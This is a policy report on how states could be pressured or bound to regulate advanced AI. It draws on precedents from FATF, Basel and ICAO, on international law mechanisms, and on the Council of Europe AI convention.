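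Julia Morse, a political scientist, described the banks' problem in a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center. Regulators expect banks to look harder at risky clients, and fines for failure can be enormous. Standard Chartered had to pay $1.1 billion over money laundering and sanctions breaches. But banks have no agreed way to measure a country's risk. FATF's list gives them a clear, public answer that they can easily put into a quantitative model.

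If a bank earns $200,000 a year from handling payments for banks in a small country, and a listing raises its checking costs by $300,000, it will probably close the accounts even if it thinks most of the customers are honest. Companies and families in the listed country then face slower and more expensive transfers. Their banks, which would normally resist regulation, lobby the government to pass whatever laws will get the country off the list. In the Philippines, the firms that handle money sent home by workers abroad pushed for reform for this reason.

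### Whether listing changes laws

Morse (2019) argued in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* that this market pressure rapidly changed national laws. About 20 countries had strong laws against terrorist financing in 2009, and more than 100 did by 2015. FATF issued the first of its current lists in February 2010, and Morse compared how quickly listed and unlisted countries adopted such laws. After 60 months, nearly all the listed countries had one, compared with about 25% of the unlisted countries. Listed countries were eight times more likely to adopt a strong law, and those that depended most on cross-border banking moved fastest.

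The gap is striking because none of the listed countries had a strong law in 2009, while about 20% of the countries that FATF never listed did. However, FATF did not choose countries at random, and listed countries also receive a good deal of diplomatic attention and a plan that specifies which laws to pass. The comparison is therefore better evidence that listing works than that it works because of banks.

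Morse tested the banks' role with quarterly lending data and found that international bank lending to a country was about 14% lower after a listing. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, challenged this finding. Missing data had reduced Morse's sample from 47 countries to 10. When they ran a simpler model on all 47 listed countries and 88 that FATF had never listed, the estimated fall was less than 3% and no longer statistically significant. They suggest that banks already consult many competing lists and buy detailed information about individual clients, so they learn little from FATF's list. On this account, governments pass laws because they expect banks to cut lending, which mostly doesn't happen.

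More recent work supports Morse. In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, an Inter-American Development Bank working paper, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) found that grey-listing reduced banking and capital inflows by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, mostly in emerging and developing economies. They also looked for a sudden change on the date FATF publishes its decision, since a country's underlying weaknesses would not change overnight, and found that inflows dropped by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Countries recovered only 40% to 70% of the loss after leaving the list. Lagarda and Verastegui also cite a study of interbank payment messages that found listed countries received 7% to 10% fewer payments.

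The dispute matters for anyone who wants to copy the method, because a method that relies on real financial harm needs an industry like banking that can inflict it. If the fear of harm is enough, a credible list might produce much of the compliance without such an industry, at least until governments notice that listed countries aren't suffering.

### Laws on paper and costs for poor countries

Passing a law is much easier than enforcing it. According to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*, FATF's president said in October 2026 that assessors had rated 84% of the outcomes they examined in the least developed countries as having low effectiveness. Enforcement also fails in rich countries. When the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and J.C. Sharman sent banks enquiries from fictitious clients who looked suspicious, many banks,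 including some in the world's main financial powers, were willing to serve them.

There is also little proof that the laws reduce crime. Morse reported that countries with strong terrorist-financing laws later suffer fewer attacks, but she cautioned that a government worried about terrorism probably takes many other measures too. No one has good data on how much money criminals launder.

The harms are easier to see. Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks may now have one, which can charge more. For a time, no foreign bank would serve Vanuatu or Nauru. Grey-listing also leads donors such as the World Bank to treat a whole country as high-risk and to slow or stop payments, according to Just Security. FATF has urged banks to assess clients individually instead of abandoning countries, but it can't compel them, since it never ordered them to leave. The Tribune's *FATF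 countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026) reported that FATF members agreed in October to tailor assessments for countries with little administrative capacity.

Similarly, a small country with no AI developers might have to create an AI regulator it doesn't need because a foreign assessor's checklist includes one.

### The Basel Committee's capital ratio

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank regulators, has no legal authority over anyone. In 1988 it agreed that internationally active banks should satisfy this rule:

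capital ÷ risk-weighted assets ≥ 8%

Capital is, roughly, the owners' money that can absorb losses. The weights reflect how risky each kind of asset is. Suppose a bank holds $100 million of business loans, weighted at 100%, $100 million of home mortgages, weighted at 50%, and $100 million of rich countries' government bonds, weighted at zero. Its risk-weighted assets are $150 million, so it needs at least $12 million of capital.

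The Basel Committee's members, then 12 countries, wrote its minimum capital ratio into their own rules, mostly by the end of 1992. The European Community did so through a directive. More than 100 countries eventually adopted some version of the ratio. It became legally binding on banks even though the Basel accord created no legal obligations between governments.

Foreign banks wanted access to London and New York, which helped the 8% capital ratio spread. The United States and Britain agreed on a joint capital standard in 1987 and signalled that they might apply it to foreign banks, which put pressure on Japan in particular. Lenders and rating agencies also began to treat banks below 8% as weak, so those banks paid more to borrow. Since 1991, American law has generally required a foreign bank to have comprehensive supervision at home before opening a US branch.

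The Basel Committee's consistency assessments, which began in 2012, were the first systematic check on whether members had copied the rules faithfully. Teams of regulators from other countries compare a member's rules with the Basel text and publish a grade on a four-step scale. In 2014 they graded the EU "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest grade, partly because it required less capital for loans to small businesses and exempted some derivatives trades from a capital charge. The EU kept both departures and faced no penalty. Lenders had little reason to punish European banks for a difference in the rules when the banks looked sound.

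The system weakened further with the last part of Basel III, the package of bank rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. The Committee finished it in December 2017 and set a start date of January 2022, which it later put back a year because of the pandemic. The EU applied most of it in January 2025 but postponed the rules on trading risks to 2027. Britain postponed its version to January 2027. American regulators proposed rules in July 2023, met fierce opposition from banks, and had still not adopted final rules at the end of 2025. The EU and Britain both cited uncertainty over American plans for their delays. Each regulator feared that its own banks would lose business if it moved first, so delay in the largest market spread to the others.

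### Aviation audits and closed runways

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is only a partial precedent because it rests on a treaty, but the way states enforce its standards is still instructive. Its 193 member states belong to the 1944 Chicago Convention, which gave ICAO's council the power to adopt technical standards without states having to ratify each one.

A state that finds it impracticable to follow a standard may depart from it, but the Convention requires it to notify ICAO of the difference. Other states must accept its certificates for aircraft and crew only if the requirements for issuing them meet ICAO's minimum. Since 1999, ICAO has audited whether governments have the laws, inspectors and procedures to oversee their airlines. It publicly flags the most serious problems as "significant safety concerns".

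ICAO can't ground a plane, but states decide which airlines can land in their territory, and some run their own assessments. The US Federal Aviation Administration has rated foreign aviation authorities since 1992, and airlines from a country that fails can't add services to the United States. The EU has kept a list of banned airlines since 2006.

ICAO auditors found in early 2015 that Thailand's aviation authority had not properly checked airlines before certifying them. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines within weeks, ICAO publicly red-flagged Thailand in June, and the United States downgraded its safety rating that December. Thailand replaced its aviation authority and recertified its airlines. ICAO removed the flag in October 2017, but Thailand did not regain the top American rating until 2025. Foreign governments acted quickly because a badly maintained Thai plane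 could crash on their own territory.

### The same steps applied to AI

All three systems rely on a rule that outsiders can check, someone to check compliance, publication of the results, and a third party with its own reason to punish bad results. Some of these elements exist for AI, but they mostly apply to companies rather than states.

| Step | FATF | Basel Committee | ICAO | Advanced AI, December 2026 |
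|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable rule | Laws and powers a country should have | Capital ratio | Technical standards | Compute thresholds, but no agreed duties for states |
| Assessor | Experts from other governments | Regulators from other countries | ICAO's auditors | None for states |
| Publication | Reports and two lists | Graded reports | Audit results and red flags | None for states |
| Third party with a reason to punish | Banks | Lenders and host regulators | Countries where the airlines land | Chip suppliers, at their governments' direction |

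An assessor would need to ask about governments instead of models. Several questions would be easy to answer, such as whether the law requires developers above a compute threshold to notify a regulator, whether the regulator can inspect them and stop a release, and whether they must report serious incidents. FATF's record suggests that asking such questions leads states to pass laws fairly quickly but reveals little about enforcement, so an AI review would also need evidence of inspections, orders and fines.

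The EU would do reasonably well on these questions today, and South Korea would pass some of them. The US federal government would fail most of them, although California, New York and Illinois would provide part of what is missing. China would fail at least the first question, because it has no compute threshold. The United States and China, which have most of the frontier developers, might therefore top the first honestly compiled list of countries that supervise such developers weakly.

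The OECD has decades of experience in peer review. It already publishes companies' reports under the Hiroshima code, but these do not grade governments. A review of AI regulators would be more sensitive than one of banking regulators, because assessors may need to see a regulator's findings about dangerous models to judge its competence. They could publish the grades and keep that evidence confidential. Letting governments veto their own grades would be more damaging than keeping the evidence secret, because nobody would learn which countries had failed.

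AI has no obvious equivalent of the banks that punish risky clients by dropping them. A hospital that buys a model from a country that supervises AI poorly breaks no law and may get a lower price. Publishing a list of such countries could even attract business to them. The economist Donato Masciandaro suggested in 2005 that FATF's early lists might have advertised places with lax financial checks, and a developer looking for light regulation could use an AI list the same way.

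Legislatures could create the missing incentive as they did for banks. A law could require cloud companies, insurers or large customers to check the origin of the models they host or use, and fine them for ignoring obvious risks. These companies would then want a simple guide to which countries supervise developers properly. Governments can also deny a country chips, which would hurt more, but the penalty would again depend on the few states that supply them.

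None of the precedents shows how to make a large economy comply. Banks could stop doing business in Nauru because they earned little there, but no international bank could leave the United States. Basel's assessors graded the EU, but the grade didn't change EU law. Thailand needed access to Japanese and American airports much more than Japan or the United States needed Thai airlines. Peer review with a market penalty works best on small and medium-sized states that depend on larger ones, but the leading AI developers are mostly in the two largest economies. This method could help stop developers from moving to lightly regulated countries, which is worth doing, but it probably couldn't make the United States or China adopt rules they reject.

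### Certifying countries instead of companies

The most developed plan to apply these precedents to AI is *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Trager, Harack and colleagues. They call their approach jurisdictional certification, and it would work as follows:

- A group of states sets up an International AI Organization, which adopts minimum standards for how a country oversees civilian AI.
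- The organisation audits governments and certifies those that meet the standards. It does not license companies or individual models.
- Certified states ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to export AI chips and other inputs to those countries.
- Both bans can themselves be conditions of certification, so every country that joins makes it more expensive to stay outside.

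Scholefield and colleagues report that the plan suggests a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the figure in the American state laws.

The design has an advantage over proposals to certify models, because auditors can already establish whether a regulator has inspectors and legal powers, while current evaluations cannot certify that a model is safe. The design also lets each country regulate in its own way above the minimum, and it avoids direct dealings between private companies and an international inspector, which governments might find hard to accept.

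The import ban is the weakest part of the plan. Software leaves few traces in a product, so customs officers cannot tell by inspecting a chair whether the furniture company used an uncertified country's chatbot to design it or write the invoices. A workable ban would have to be narrower, such as one on AI services and products that contain an AI model. It would then miss a developer that uses its best model only internally. A government could also put a project out of reach by calling it military, since the plan covers civilian AI.

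Certified states could probably defend an AI import ban under trade law if they judged every country by the same standard, accepted different rules that were comparably effective, and tried to negotiate first. They would also need to show that the ban served a purpose the WTO's exceptions recognise, such as protecting human life. The precedent is a US ban on shrimp from countries that the United States had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. The United States lost at the WTO in 1998 because it had applied the ban arbitrarily and negotiated seriously with only some of the affected countries. It then made the scheme more flexible, and the Appellate Body accepted the revised version in 2001.

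The scheme's success would depend mostly on who joined first. If the United States and the EU both required certification, few countries could realistically refuse. If the United States stayed out, certified countries would have to ban American AI products or exempt them, and an exemption that large would ruin the scheme. Trager and colleagues say the plan could follow once states agree on the risks and on minimum standards. States have not reached that agreement, and the American position at the Shenzhen summit makes it unlikely soon.

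A smaller version could start without the import ban. Several governments could publish assessments of one another's AI oversight and use them when deciding on chip licences or public contracts. The assessments would at least make Washington less arbitrary in judging which countries cooperate on chips.

### What the network of AI institutes has tested

The government institutes that test AI models are the obvious candidates to supply assessors. The members of their international network are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. UK AI Security Institute (2026) describes the network's work on common evaluation methods, including a best-practice document published this year.

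The network had run three joint testing exercises by mid-2025:

- In November 2024, some members tested one of Meta's Llama models on general knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages.
- The second exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), and the results appeared in February 2025.
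- The third covered agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity among the subjects. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, as the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) noted.

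All three joint exercises aimed to improve the tests. This is useful groundwork for mutual recognition, but a joint exercise does not decide whether a model may go on sale, and none assessed a government. The UK AI Security Institute names participants in the third exercise from nine of the ten members, all except the United States.

The network has since moved further from enforcement. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, members confirmed a new mandate centred on measurement, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. They dropped "safety institutes" from the name and renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. Scholefield and colleagues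 had instead proposed a treaty that would give a network of institutes the authority to pause dangerous development.

*Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI changes too fast for a central regulator, and that many overlapping groups can adapt better and survive the failure of any one of them. This is persuasive for research and for writing standards, but penalties need more coordination, because a bank or a chip supplier can act on one authoritative list more easily than on ten inconsistent ones. FATF combines central coordination with a network, with a small group that sets the rules and regional bodies that apply them.

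The network could not assess states today. It has expertise in models but no agreed standard for governments, and its members have given it no mandate to judge one another. Many institutes would also lack independence, since they belong to the governments that would be assessed. FATF had the same weakness and dealt with it by sending experts from several other countries. It also began without penalties. Its founders gave it a one-year mandate to compare practices and rejected blacklists, and it published its first blacklist in 2000, after 11 years.

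A realistic next step would be a voluntary review of two or three members' AI regulators by experts from the other members. The network could borrow the OECD's procedures and invite non-members to take part. The review's value would depend on whether the reviewers published criticisms by name and later checked whether anything had changed. If every government got a good grade or could hide a bad one, companies and other governments would have no criticism to act on.

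## Binding states under international law without a new treaty

Peer review and the threat of lost business can put pressure on a government to comply, but it remains legally free to refuse. International law can remove some of that freedom without a new treaty. States can create obligations through shared practice, a public promise, the UN Security Council, or an amendment to a treaty they joined decades ago. One binding treaty on AI already exists, but it covers only part of the subject and had not taken effect by late October 2026.

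### Custom

Customary international law consists of rules that states follow in practice and accept as law. It binds states even if they have not signed a treaty, although on the usual view a rule does not bind a state that persistently objected while it was forming.

In *North Sea Continental Shelf* (1969), the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, set out the test for whether a rule has become custom. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted their North Sea seabed boundaries with West Germany to run at an equal distance from each country's coast, and West Germany disagreed. A 1958 convention contained that rule, but West Germany had not ratified it, so its neighbours argued that the rule had become custom. The court asked whether states, including those the rule specially affected, had followed it in an extensive and virtually uniform way. It also asked whether they had done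 so because they believed the law required it, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*.

Denmark and the Netherlands lost on both points. They could cite about 15 boundaries drawn at equal distance, but more than half of the states concerned had joined the convention or soon would, so those states were presumably just applying it. The court found no evidence that the others felt legally obliged. It noted that states almost always perform many ceremonial acts out of courtesy or convenience. But it accepted that a new custom could form in a short time.

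How quickly customary law can form is disputed, and the main example comes from space law. In December 1963, six years after the first satellite, the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted a declaration of legal principles for outer space, including that no state could claim the Moon and that governments were responsible for what their private companies did in space. Assembly resolutions are normally recommendations, but the American delegate said the principles reflected international law as UN members accepted it, and the Soviet delegate promised to respect them.

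Two years later the lawyer Bin Cheng argued that states could create "instant" custom this way. In his view the shared belief makes a custom, and practice is only evidence of the belief. If all UN members clearly agree that a rule is law, they don't need decades of conduct to confirm it.

Critics answer that governments can vote for a resolution at little risk, and often do so because they think it won't bind them. The 1963 declaration said only that states "should be guided by" its principles. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, rejected instant custom in 2018. It concluded that a custom needs both practice and acceptance as law, and that a resolution cannot create one by itself. Governments evidently wanted something firmer, since they put the space principles into a treaty in 1967. The critics are more convincing, but the declaration still carried unusual weight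 because the only two countries then launching satellites both supported it.

An AI declaration would need similar support from the United States and China. In March 2024, the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI without a vote. The United States proposed it, but the text mostly encourages states to act and leaves out military uses. The American position has since changed. Trump told the Assembly in September 2026 that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI", according to The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026). Because the United States has many of the leading AI developers, it would count as a specially affected state, and a rule it opposed could hardly become general custom. If one did, the United States could claim to be a persistent objector. Other states might reply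 that a blanket rejection of global schemes is too vague to count as an objection to a particular rule.

Shared compute thresholds are not yet evidence of *opinio juris*. None of the governments that adopted 10²⁶ FLOP presented the number as required by international law. When Trump revoked the executive order that had introduced the figure, no government appears to have complained that the United States had broken an obligation. State practice is also limited, since only South Korea and three American states have adopted the figure, and the EU uses a lower one.

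The evidence to look for is how governments explain their actions. A parliament might justify a new threshold by citing a duty to other countries, or a foreign ministry might protest on legal grounds when a neighbour repeals one. The ICJ observed in *Nicaragua* (1986) that even a state that breaks a rule confirms it if the state defends itself by claiming an exception.

An older rule of customary international law may already apply to AI. In 1946, two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters and 44 sailors died. The ICJ held in *Corfu Channel* (1949) that Albania must have known about the mines and was responsible for failing to warn the ships. A state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. A government that knew an AI system on its territory was attacking foreign hospitals, and could stop it, would probably breach the same duty if it did nothing.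 The victim would have to prove what the government knew. The duty is also a poor substitute for regulation, because it provides little basis for requiring tests of a model before anyone suspects a problem.

### Promises by a single state

Australia and New Zealand sued France in 1973 over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. While the cases were pending, the French president and his ministers announced several times that the 1974 atmospheric tests would be the last. In *Nuclear Tests* (1974), the ICJ held that these statements legally bound France, and it ended the cases because there was nothing left to decide. France had signed no agreement and received nothing in return, but the court found that it had spoken publicly and intended to be bound, which was enough.

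The International Law Commission turned this and later rulings into a set of guiding principles in 2006. The main ones are:

- A state must make the declaration publicly and show that it intends to be bound. Speech is as good as writing.
- The speaker must have authority. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers always do, and other ministers may have it within their own fields.
- The terms must be clear and specific. In case of doubt, a court should read them narrowly.
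- The declaration cannot impose duties on another state that has not accepted them.
- The state cannot revoke the declaration arbitrarily, particularly if others have relied on it.

A promise can bind a state to very little if a court reads it narrowly. When France announced new underground nuclear tests in 1995, New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to reopen its 1974 case against French testing. The court refused because the 1974 judgment had concerned only tests in the atmosphere.

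The day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. In China's account, which Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) took from the state news agency Xinhua, Xi called on both sides to keep AI under human control, but there is no mention of military decisions.

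Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024 and agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, and an official Chinese summary echoed the White House's wording, according to BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024).

| | Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Trump and Xi, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American account | Written White House statement | Television interview with the Treasury secretary |
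| Chinese account | Official summary makes the same point | Human control of AI in general |
| Subject | Decision to use nuclear weapons | "Major" military actions, or any military decision |
| Key wording | "Affirmed the need to maintain human control" | Humans "should always be involved" |
| Legally binding? | Probably not | Almost certainly not |

The 2026 account fails several of the Commission's tests. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes Bessent as the lead American official on relations with China, so he may have had authority to announce the result of the talks. But a Treasury secretary does not command the armed forces, and no American official can promise anything on China's behalf. The terms are not specific either, since Bessent spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at another of major operations only. An officer who approves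 a hundred machine-selected targets in an hour is arguably "involved" in each decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders could come to rely on a machine's recommendations under wartime pressure.

Trump said the two leaders favoured at least minimal guardrails for AI but had not discussed what "minimal" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

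The governments could have written the agreement down. In September both had published accounts of their plan for an AI incident channel, and on the day of the Shenzhen talks Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin of Russia issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, found that the three governments' published versions differed mainly in the order of the names. None of the declaration's reported points concerns AI. Writing the agreement down would not have been enough to make it binding, though. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), which makes it hard to argue that he meant to accept a legal duty.

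The Lima statement is better evidence of a shared position, because both governments recorded it and the subject is narrow. But it affirms a need without promising anything. The ICJ has also been reluctant to find a binding promise where two states could easily have signed an agreement. Mali's president once told a journalist that his country would accept a mediation commission's findings. In a 1986 border case, the court held that this remark did not bind Mali, because nothing had stopped Mali and its neighbour from making a formal agreement. The same reasoning would apply to the United States and China.

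A binding version would be a short public statement by each president, in matching words, that his country *will not* launch certain operations unless a commander at a specified level has approved them. The presidents could also make this commitment in the record of a meeting. In 1994 the ICJ treated minutes signed by the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain as an international agreement, although Bahrain's minister said he had never intended to make one.

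Compliance would be harder to ensure. In 2022 the United States pledged not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests, and more than 30 countries followed. Good radar can detect the debris from such a test, but nobody outside a command centre can see whether an officer or a machine made a decision. Neither the United States nor China accepts the ICJ's general jurisdiction. The main benefit of a clear promise would be that other governments could quote it and a later president could not drop it without explanation.

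AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the presidents will next meet in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. If they publish a common text there, their promise to involve humans in military AI decisions will have started to become binding. If officials on one side stop mentioning it or start calling it an aspiration, it was probably never a promise.

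### Security Council resolutions

The UN Security Council is the only body that can impose a new legal duty on nearly every state at once. Under the UN Charter, all members must carry out its decisions, and once it finds a threat to international peace, it can order measures short of force. It has normally aimed these measures at particular countries, but since 2001 it has several times ordered every state to pass laws, most notably in Resolutions 1373 and 1540.

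The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1373 on 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington. It required all states to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and report on their progress within 90 days. Resolution 1540 followed in April 2004, after the discovery that a Pakistani scientist, A.Q. Khan, had run a network that sold nuclear technology. It required states to prohibit non-state actors from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control exports of related materials. Both votes were unanimous, and the Council set up a committee for each resolution to review states' reports.

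Many governments and lawyers objected that the Council was acting as a legislature. The Charter's drafters had expected it to respond to specific crises, but these resolutions laid down general rules with no end date. In effect, the Council's fifteen members had written a treaty that bound about 190 states. Pakistan voted for Resolution 1540 as a Council member in 2004, but argued that the Council had no right to legislate for the world.

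Defenders reply that the Charter lets the Council decide what threatens peace, and nothing in it limits the threat to a single event. They add that a treaty would have taken years and would not have covered the countries that most needed it. Before the vote on Resolution 1540, the Council held an open debate where dozens of other states spoke. This improved the process, but it remained fundamentally unfair because five members can block any rule that would constrain them.

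The Security Council's five permanent members are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. A resolution needs nine votes and no veto from any of them, although a permanent member can abstain and let it pass. The United States would probably veto any resolution that required governments to license frontier developers. In the Shenzhen declaration, three of the five called the principle of state consent "of fundamental importance", as Anews' *China, Russia, US say nuclear war cannot be won* (2026) reports. They were mainly complaining about international courts, but the principle is also hard to reconcile with ordering unwilling countries to pass AI laws.

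A narrower resolution is easier to imagine. The permanent members accepted Resolution 1540 partly because it restricted terrorists and smugglers without limiting their own arsenals. A similar resolution on AI would not address a race between governments, but it could require every state to criminalize the use of models to develop biological weapons and to make developers protect the weights of models that could help.

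Resolution 1540 may already require states to protect some AI model weights. It covers technology on a state's own control list that could be used to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A government that listed the weights of a specialised biology model could therefore argue that international law requires it to guard them. The argument is untested, and the United States has just repealed its own control on model weights.

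Resolution 1373 also shows that a legal duty can achieve little alone. Morse found that strong laws against terrorist financing began to spread rapidly only after 2009, eight years after the Council ordered every state to act. Morse's standard for a strong law was demanding, and other countries had weaker laws, but most governments seem not to have taken the duty seriously until they faced FATF's assessors and feared losing banks.

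### Amending treaties that already exist

Some treaties let their members adopt new technical rules that bind every party except those that object. The clearest example comes from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. Aviation standards work similarly.

The IMO learned from a failure. Under its 1960 convention on safety at sea, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the parties had formally accepted it. Governments were slow to do the paperwork, and none of the amendments to that convention ever took effect. The 1974 version reversed the default for most technical rules, a method called tacit acceptance:

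1. A committee open to all the parties adopts an amendment by a two-thirds majority of those voting.
2. The parties then have a fixed period to object, normally two years and never less than one.
3. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage.
4. Otherwise it takes effect six months later for every party that has not objected.

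Silence now counts as consent, so a busy or indifferent government becomes bound. States agreed to this procedure when they joined, which makes it easier to defend than Security Council legislation.

Tacit acceptance can also make a voluntary code binding. After the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987, killing 193 people, investigators blamed the company's management as well as the crew. The IMO adopted a voluntary code on safety management in 1993. An amendment the next year made it compulsory, and it began to apply to passenger ships and tankers in July 1998. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the code regulates how a company runs its operations, but port authorities can detain a ship that lacks the right certificate.

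The IMO is now doing the same for ships that sail with little or no crew, many of which rely on AI. In 2025 it scheduled a voluntary code for 2026 and a compulsory one to be in force by January 2032. None of the prominent AI pledges has a date for a binding successor.

Two things limit how far this can be copied for AI in general. An amendment has to stay within the subject of its treaty, so the IMO can regulate the software that steers a ship but not how a laboratory trains a chatbot. Powerful states can also stop a rule before it reaches the stage where silence counts as acceptance. In October 2025 the IMO's members were due to adopt a charge on ships' greenhouse gas emissions. The United States threatened supporters with tariffs, visa restrictions and port fees, and members voted 57 to 49 to put off the decision for a year.

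The ITU is a more tempting candidate because it already works on AI and digital networks. Its Recommendations are voluntary, but its Radio Regulations are binding, and governments revise them at a conference every three or four years. A member that stays silent for three years after a revision takes effect counts as having consented to it. The ITU could use this procedure to set rules for the frequencies that autonomous drones or satellites use, and perhaps to require these systems to stop transmitting when they cause interference.

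The ITU could not use the procedure to cap training compute or require safety tests before a model's release, because neither has much to do with radio. Its separate telecommunication regulations are no better suited, since governments agreed in 2012 that they do not cover the content of communications. In Dubai that year, 89 of the 144 delegations entitled to sign the revised regulations did so. The United States, Britain and many others refused, largely because they feared that governments would gain more control over the internet. A proposal to give the ITU power over AI models would reopen that dispute and would probably require amending the ITU's constitution, which would in effect mean negotiating a new treaty.

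A treaty about AI itself, with a technical annex that can be amended by tacit acceptance, would avoid the problem of scope. States would still have to conclude that first treaty, but they could agree on a modest text and add compute thresholds or test methods later without ratifying again.

### The Council of Europe convention

The nearest thing to such a treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council of Europe, a 46-state human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted it on 17 May 2024, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). The United States, Japan, Canada and other outside countries helped to draft it, but China did not. The parties must ensure that AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to Mobile World Live, the convention's contents include risk and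 impact assessments, measures to reduce harm, and possible bans or moratoria on certain systems.

The convention was not yet in force in late October 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU, which the Council of Europe (2026) dates to 15 May 2026. The convention takes effect three months after the fifth ratification, and at least three of the five must come from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so the convention needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from members such as Norway, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The US signed under the Biden administration, and ratification under Trump looks very unlikely.

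Even in force, the convention would leave out much of what worries people about advanced AI. National defence is outside its scope, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights. A laboratory could therefore train a dangerous model and use it only internally, and the convention would largely not apply.

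The convention is also weak on private companies. Each party must apply it to its public authorities but can choose how to deal with the private sector. According to declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database, Norway will apply the convention's main duties to private actors directly, the EU will do so through the AI Act, and Ukraine promises only "other appropriate measures".

Enforcement depends mostly on the parties themselves. Each party sets up its own oversight body and reports to a conference of the parties within two years of joining, then periodically. Parties settle disputes by negotiation, and the convention provides for no court, fines or inspections. It would score high on obligation but low on precision and delegation, much like the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer.

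The convention could still be useful by making domestic law harder to repeal. At present the EU can amend or abolish the AI Act without having to justify the change to anyone. If the convention took effect, the EU could not abolish the Act's rules for companies without either replacing them or breaching a duty to Norway, Japan or any other party. That protection is loose because the convention sets no thresholds or dates, so the EU could probably have postponed its high-risk rules even if the convention had been in force. It also protects only existing laws. A party with weak rules could ratify the convention without changing them by describing them as appropriate measures.

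## Choosing the order in which partial agreements are added

Governments that can't agree on a comprehensive AI treaty still have to decide what to negotiate first. They could start with a technical task that nobody objects to, a strict agreement among a few countries, or a vague one among many. Governments have tried all three on other issues, and the early choices affected how binding the later rules became.

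### Starting with one industry

The political theorist David Mitrany argued in *A Working Peace System* (1943) for functionalism, in which states cooperate through separate agencies for practical jobs such as shipping and aviation. Each agency would have only the members and powers its job required, so nobody would have to agree on a world constitution first. The Universal Postal Union, which has helped mail move between hostile countries since the 1870s, is a good example. The approach fails when a technical question starts to affect money or power, as it did in Dubai when the ITU's members disagreed about the internet.

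The political scientist Ernst Haas argued that integration in one area creates pressure to integrate in connected areas, an effect known as spillover. His main case was the European Coal and Steel Community, which France, West Germany, Italy and the three Benelux countries set up in the early 1950s. After the six governments removed tariffs on steel, railways still distorted the market by charging more for foreign freight, so the governments had to deal with transport too. Companies and trade unions also began to organise at the European level. In 1957 the six countries signed treaties that created a general common market and an atomic energy community.

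The Coal and Steel Community shows that integration can start with a narrow subject, but it is poor evidence that integration can start with weak commitments. The Community began with a treaty, and its executive, the High Authority, could tax coal and steel production and fine companies. Its court could overrule the High Authority. AI diplomacy, by contrast, has mostly started with broad subjects and almost no authority.

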